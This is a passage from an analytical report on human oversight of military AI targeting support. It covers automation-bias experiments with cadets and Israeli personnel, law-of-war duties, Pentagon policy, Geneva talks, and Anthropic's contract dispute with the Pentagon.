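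After most of a cadet's answers, a "team member" gave a second opinion, and the cadet could then keep or change the answer. The screen described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. They had taken the same test in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults. The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a person could see the right answer in the picture in those rounds.

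| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows differ because they use different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 trials, but the advice was right in about half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice there. Dividing the 20 cases by 258, half the trials, gives 7.8 percent. For the public, 143 out of 796 gives 18.0 percent. Both are close to the adjusted rates, which Kahn and colleagues calculated from the wrong-advice trials alone, after allowing for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. A commander who wants to know how often an officer would accept a machine's error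 needs the higher figures.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. But the original gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't seem to explain it.

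### Did they really reject right advice 45 percent of the time?

Most of the rejections in the third row of the table probably don't reflect distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a person switched answers, so a cadet who had already answered "enemy" and then received the advice "enemy" seems to count as rejecting it. If half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct suggestions, or 89 percent, which is hard to believe unless most of those suggestions matched answers they had already given. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

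A rough correction is to assume that people's first answers were as accurate as they were during practice. The cadets would then have started out wrong in about 59 of their 258 trials with right advice, and they switched in 29, or about half. The public would have started out wrong in about 382 of 796 and switched in 78, or about a fifth. The paper finds no difference between the groups in algorithm aversion, but on these assumptions the cadets were better at both accepting corrections and refusing errors. Time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than during practice. Even if only 65 percent of those answers were right, the cadets would have accepted about a third of the corrections. The researchers could settle this by counting only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer.

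The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, so this finding is weak evidence that soldiers' main failing is that they trust the advice too little.

### Limits of the comparison

The public took the test three years before the cadets, and many people started using chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for recognising a tail shape, but less so for deciding whether to believe an AI. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited, and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

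The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that a machine fails to flag, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them and always answered before the advice appeared. Some staff involved in the Minab strike reportedly made this kind of error when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, which would be unacceptable in real software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has more reason to stop checking than a cadet judging ten aircraft. The 8.3 percent may therefore be too low an estimate for routine use of a good system.

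### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn used the same aircraft test in their survey to study how experience with AI changes reliance on it. They measured experience with an index that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence, arguing that people who know a little about AI think they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

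These rates cover right and wrong advice together, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. The results for people who had done badly during practice are stronger evidence. When the AI's advice led them to change an answer, the share of changes for the better rose with their AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. The result for the people with the most AI background is less certain, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

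In the West Point analysis, people's background in AI had no clear effect on whether they followed wrong advice. But the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curved relationship.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a system used to select targets. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

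Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. More detailed information removed the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they check its advice well, because it compares their trust in a machine with their trust in an officer. If participants approved 80 percent of mistaken strikes proposed by an officer and 70 percent of those proposed by a machine, they would trust the machine less but still approve most of its mistakes.

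The finding also seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, think the early reports of such quick checks were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But that choice can also lead to quick checks, since officers have less reason to look for errors when their superiors have already accepted a certain error rate. A survey can't easily reproduce that pressure, or the boredom of checking dozens of targets in one shift.

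### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior officers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as precision, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 in descriptions with the most civilian deaths.

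These preferences are sensible, but how much officers say they trust AI is a poor guide to how well they check its advice. An officer who insists on human control in a survey can still click "accept" without checking at the end of a long shift. Another officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", and someone who acted on that might reject even a correct warning that a building is a school.

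### From one word to a page of text

The aircraft experiments didn't use a language model, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account describes the Israeli replica as one. These results may therefore not apply to text written by a language model.

A cadet could check the label "enemy" against three visible features in ten seconds. An officer who reads "four launchers probably reached the north shed on 9 May" would have to open several reports and perhaps listen to a recording to check it. An officer without time for this is in much the same position as someone judging an aircraft with a hidden tail. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This suggests that people rely on advice more when they are less able to check it, though the shorter time limit may also have contributed.

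A page also contains many claims. If three of them are wrong, and the officer has an 8.3 percent chance of accepting each wrong claim, independently of the others, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.917³, or about 23 percent. At the public's rate of 18.2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent. Both calculations assume that the officer checks every claim against its source.

Fluent explanations could increase or decrease people's reliance on a machine's advice. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to approve the machine's strikes as a human officer's. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If people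 respond to that fluency, they will reject right advice less often and follow wrong advice more often, though none of these experiments tested this prediction on a model's text.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is that people write down their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Every participant in the two aircraft experiments did this, so the results can't show whether it helps. A proper test would give half the participants the machine's advice at the start.

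People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Confidence in a first answer therefore seems to protect people from bad advice, but it could also stop them accepting a correction, as happened on the USS Vincennes.

Asking people to form their own opinion before they see the machine's output is easier with object detectors than with summaries. An analyst can look at an image before the detector's yellow box appears, but nobody can form an opinion of 600 reports without reading them. The officer could instead read three of the original reports and note what they suggest before opening the summary.

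### Source links and labels

According to Romeo and Conti's review, the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently. This is a reason to prefer source links to longer explanations, provided people open and read the sources. A link that people trust without opening could make matters worse, since language models often cite relevant pages that don't support the claim.

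The Israeli result supports giving officers more information, but mainly as a way to reduce their aversion to the machine's advice. According to the abstract, explanations also led officers to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. To show that explanations improve decisions, researchers would need to report approvals of good and bad strikes separately.

Labels describing how well a system has been tested clearly affect behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. (The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so the ratio is safer to use than the exact figures.) The researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate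 than the other, and the cadets had no way to check the label. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if the label were informative. An honest test record could help officers decide when to rely on a system, but an exaggerated one from a vendor could mislead them just as effectively.

### Planted errors

A headquarters could plant outputs it knows are wrong and count how many its staff accept. The aircraft experiments measured people in much the same way, but they didn't test whether planting errors regularly makes people more careful. It might, because people have been found to check less when a machine is always accurate, and planted errors would make mistakes common enough to be worth looking for.

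A test with too few planted errors can make staff look better at checking than they are. If staff accept 8.3 percent of wrong outputs, there is about an 18 percent chance that they will reject all the errors in a test with 20, and the headquarters might conclude that its checks are perfect. With 100 errors, it would expect staff to accept about eight, and a result between three and 14 would be unsurprising. The tests should run on old cases or in a separate exercise, so that a false target can never reach an aircrew.

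### Training

The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but they don't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, and they made fewer than half as many automation-bias errors as the public. But the academy also selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in combat, so they may have taken the test more seriously. If knowledge of AI had protected them, those who knew more would probably have done better, but the analysis found no such effect.

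Kahn and colleagues do not settle on a cause and suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and more experienced officers. An academy could find out more by randomly assigning some classes to take the training a term early, then testing all the classes before the rest take it. The test should include missed alerts and correct advice as well as wrong advice, since a course that only warns cadets about automation bias might teach them to reject all advice from a machine.

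## What do law, policy and contracts require of the human decision?

The law of war makes commanders responsible for checking a target and weighing the harm to civilians, whatever software they use. But no public rule, American or international, seems to specify how much a person must check when a language model has prepared the decision. Most of the recent rules and supplier contracts deal with weapons that attack without human approval, a category that doesn't include Maven.

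### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the parties to a conflict must tell civilians apart from combatants, avoid causing civilians disproportionate harm, and take whatever precautions they can to spare them. The treaty that sets out these duties most fully is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts all three duties in some form.

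The table applies them to the suspected missile launcher from the first section, which drove past a farmhouse.

| Duty | What a model's summary can supply | What the commander has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives | Sightings, radio calls and older records of the vehicle | Whether the evidence is good enough to treat it as a launcher |
| Proportionality: don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | How many people live in the farmhouse and what the launcher has done so far | Whether the harm would be excessive |
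| Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm | The age of each image, and other weapons, times and routes | Which checks and delays the situation allows |

Distinction depends mostly on facts, so good information can come close to settling it. Proportionality requires a judgement that a summary can inform but not replace, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Two careful commanders with the same facts can therefore disagree. A model's written assessment of proportionality may be sensible, but a person still has to adopt that judgement and answer for it.

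A summary can also leave out facts the commander needs to weigh. An estimate of six expected civilian deaths could describe a house where a family of six is always at home, or a school that is empty on four days out of five and holds 30 children on the fifth. If the strike would kill everyone inside, the average is the same, because 0.2 × 30 = 6. But in the second case the commander can avoid these deaths by finding out when the school is empty and striking then.

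### Can a commander rely on a claim without a source?

Lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators find later. Britain and several other states stated this interpretation when they ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A commander can therefore make an honest mistake without breaking the law. It is less clear whether it is reasonable to rely on a model's output that nobody can trace to its sources.

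Commanders have always relied on some claims they couldn't trace. An intelligence agency may hide an informant's name even from the officer who plans the strike, and an experienced analyst can't always explain why a vehicle looks wrong. If a launcher is about to fire, nobody has time to open 15 reports. If a model has a good measured record on similar material, trusting it may be more reasonable than trusting a tired analyst without one.

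The counterargument is that precautions include verification, and an officer who can't see the sources can't tell whether "four launchers" comes from four witnesses or one repeated rumour. An agency that withholds an informant's name usually grades the informant's reliability, but a sentence written by a model may have no grade. The defence based on a measured record also requires one, and no public record seems to exist for intelligence summaries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list commanders deferring to faulty AI planning advice among the risks of military AI.

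Whether it is reasonable to rely on a model's output that can't be fully traced probably depends on which part is untraceable. Nobody can trace everything that shaped a model's weights, but the same is true of what an analyst has learned, so this alone doesn't make reliance unreasonable. Relying on a claim with no link to a report is harder to defend, since retrieval software can provide one. What counts as feasible also depends on the tools. An officer in a hurry has much less excuse for using an old image if finding a newer one takes one click instead of a morning. Better software can therefore raise the standard of care for the people who use it. No court seems to have tested this reasoning on a language model.

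### Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, from January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It exempts cyber tools, unarmed platforms and mines, among other things. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding.

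The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target for a missile-defence system, and then lets it fire by itself, may be exercising an appropriate level of judgement. Officials often use the phrase "human in the loop", which describes a stricter standard than the directive sets.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon issued the update. The instruction calls for respect for the chain of command and for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems, but it doesn't indicate whether the new version will keep the phrase about human judgement.

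NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. The revision is unclassified, but the military hasn't released it, so the 2018 edition is still the latest public version. The new text describes current practice as a human initiating actions and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

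A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present systems and the new chapter is about future ones, so the reply doesn't contradict the doctrine. The change from initiating actions to monitoring them would still matter a great deal, because an action that would have waited for a busy officer to start it could go ahead unless somebody stopped it.

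### Why software that only recommends can escape the rules

If a drone's own software selects a launcher and fires on it, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, and senior officials must review it. If Maven identifies the launcher and an officer clicks "approve" after nine seconds, the drone that fires no longer meets the definition, because a person has selected the target. This is true even if the officer didn't know why Maven had identified the launcher.

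The directive mentions software that finds, cues or ranks possible targets, but as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. A headquarters program that sends its results to a person, who then gives orders to a separate unit, is easier to classify as an information system. International definitions leave the same gap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that software advising commanders may shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and so may fall outside strict definitions. They quote American submissions to the United Nations that define autonomous weapons by their ability to attack "without further intervention by an operator".

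One reason for the line is that an officer who can reject a strike is a safeguard if the officer uses that power. Another is that a rule covering everything that informs a commander could extend to spreadsheets and weather forecasts. The three duties also apply to the strike whichever side of the line the software falls on. But no one has to review the exempt software before it is used, which is when a bad ranking formula or a model that leaves out dates would be easiest to fix.

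### The 2023 declaration and the talks in Geneva

The widest international text on this kind of software is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Its definition of military AI covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within the law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, make the methods and data auditable by their own defence staff, and train users to limit automation bias. These measures address most of what went wrong in the cases described earlier, but the declaration isn't binding and has no inspectors or penalties.

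The main talks on binding rules cover only autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

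According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down.

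Both descriptions are fair, because the conference agreed on a purpose and a timetable after more than ten years of discussion but left open whether the result will be binding. For Maven, the scope of the talks matters more than their legal force, because they cover only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. Unless the experts widen that definition, even a strict treaty would not stop an officer from approving a model's targets at nine seconds each.

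### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because so little law or policy covers this software, disputes over limits came to center on suppliers' contracts. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) dates Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon to July 2025. The agreement was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of AI for national security.

This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept.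 Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Both sides had serious arguments. Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private companies shouldn't decide which operations are acceptable. A commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. But the law has few specific rules for AI, so requiring a use to be lawful leaves many questions about acceptable use unsettled.

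On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still in progress. An official told the BBC on 5 October that the department had stopped using the products.

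Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order in the company's favour on 26 March and ruled for it on four of five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her view that Claude is "no riskier to the national security" than any other black-box model. She also noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. That proposal is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

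On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the statute in the California case required a bad motive on the supplier's part, whereas the Washington majority held that the second statute, a 2018 procurement law, required only a reasonable belief that the product posed a risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malice.

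The majority judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They were concerned that the company trains restrictions into Claude and might extend them to work the Pentagon thought its contract covered.

The two courts' findings about the technology can be reconciled. Lin found that Anthropic has no secret access to models already running in national security systems, so it couldn't switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. However, a refusal trained into the model's weights can happen without such access. The Pentagon's worry about refusals was therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse some requests, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

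The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided yet.

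Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, did not prohibit the work Claude reportedly did in Maven, which involved intelligence on Iran and lists of targets for an officer to approve. Even if the Pentagon had agreed to everything Anthropic asked for, Claude could have continued drafting targets, with no restriction on how quickly it did so.

### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

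OpenAI also has limits, and the Pentagon accepted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July company statement that lists three. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Only the third comes close to covering targeting software, but it probably doesn't cover a target list, because a decision that an officer approves isn't fully automated.

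The contract wording that OpenAI published in February 2026 is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The wording allows all lawful uses and prohibits using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main such policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon is rewriting it. If the policy comes to require less human control, the contract's limit may shrink too. This probably explains much of why OpenAI reached a deal and Anthropic didn't, since Anthropic wanted a limit that wouldn't change with the policy.

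Google's and xAI's contracts aren't public. Hegseth's order applied to AI contracts generally, so both companies have probably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it. Press reports from early 2026 support this, describing xAI as agreeing to the standard for classified work. Google reportedly added that its models shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but accepted that it has no veto over lawful operations. By these accounts, Anthropic's terms were the strictest, OpenAI's and Google's restate limits that mostly depend on the government's own rules, and xAI's restrict use the least.

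The June memorandum makes it harder for any supplier to enforce a limit later. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the terms also cover material modifications. This helps a headquarters, because a sudden change to a model can invalidate its tests. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may also have to wait for permission to fix it. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for following rules on privacy and civil liberties, but not for how carefully they check a model's targets.

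### Rules that would cover advice

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must depend on machine learning that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, at least one function that needs machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, "with or without human oversight". The table applies the criteria to software described in this report and to the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it.

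| System | Meets both criteria? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that ranks suspected launchers | Yes | It advises on whom to strike |
| Object detector that marks vehicles for targeting staff | Yes | Its labels feed the same decision |
| Formula that ranks aircraft by flight time | No | It uses no machine learning |
| ChatGPT filling in travel forms | No | It has nothing to do with lethal force |
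| Language model that translates intercepts | Unclear | Some translations end up in target folders |
| Harpy | No | It follows simple, predictable rules |

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the Harpy but not the language model. These criteria cover the language model, though not the Harpy, so they address the gap in the rules most directly. The translation row shows their weakness, which is that almost any intelligence tool can eventually contribute to a strike. A regulator would have to decide how many steps from a strike a tool can be and still be covered. The rule might sensibly cover any tool whose output can enter a target folder, including the one that translated *izdeliya* in the brickworks case.

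Wei and Shu want the state to own everything around the model. Commercial models would produce summaries and options in a common format, and government software would choose the model, apply the rules, keep the logs and hold each result until an authorised person approves it. Staff could reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and return to an earlier version of a model if a new one caused problems. One of their tests is whether a mission could continue after a supplier withdrew. The Pentagon would have done poorly on this test, since it spent seven months removing Claude.

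This design would address the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had 120 days to prepare for buying models from several vendors. But Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual and untested. Replaceable models also make a supplier's refusal less effective as an outside check, and the design adds no other. A government that owns the approval step can decide whether it involves careful review or a single click.

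Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law, and the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. It is debatable whether software that only advises counts as a means or method. A Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment sets a ten-day target for reviewing weapons and exempts non-weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If officials applied the same approach to Maven, classifying it as an information system would remove most of the scrutiny.

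A useful review would measure how often the model leaves out a date or a mention of a hospital in a particular job, such as summarising reports on suspected launchers. The counter-drone memo lets the services repeat a safety review only when a material change creates new risk. Replacing Claude with another model should count as a material change.

Of the proposals, audit records would require the least effort and are closest to existing practice. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September require software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those rules apply to software development, not targeting. A version for targeting would also record the prompt, the passages the search returned, the text the officer saw, which sources the officer opened and how much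 time passed before the approval.

Such a log would let an investigator test whether reliance on a model was reasonable, but it could also be unfair to the officer. A record that the officer could have opened the newest image with one click looks damning if it omits the 400 other targets that were waiting, so the log should include the queue and the name of whoever set the deadline.
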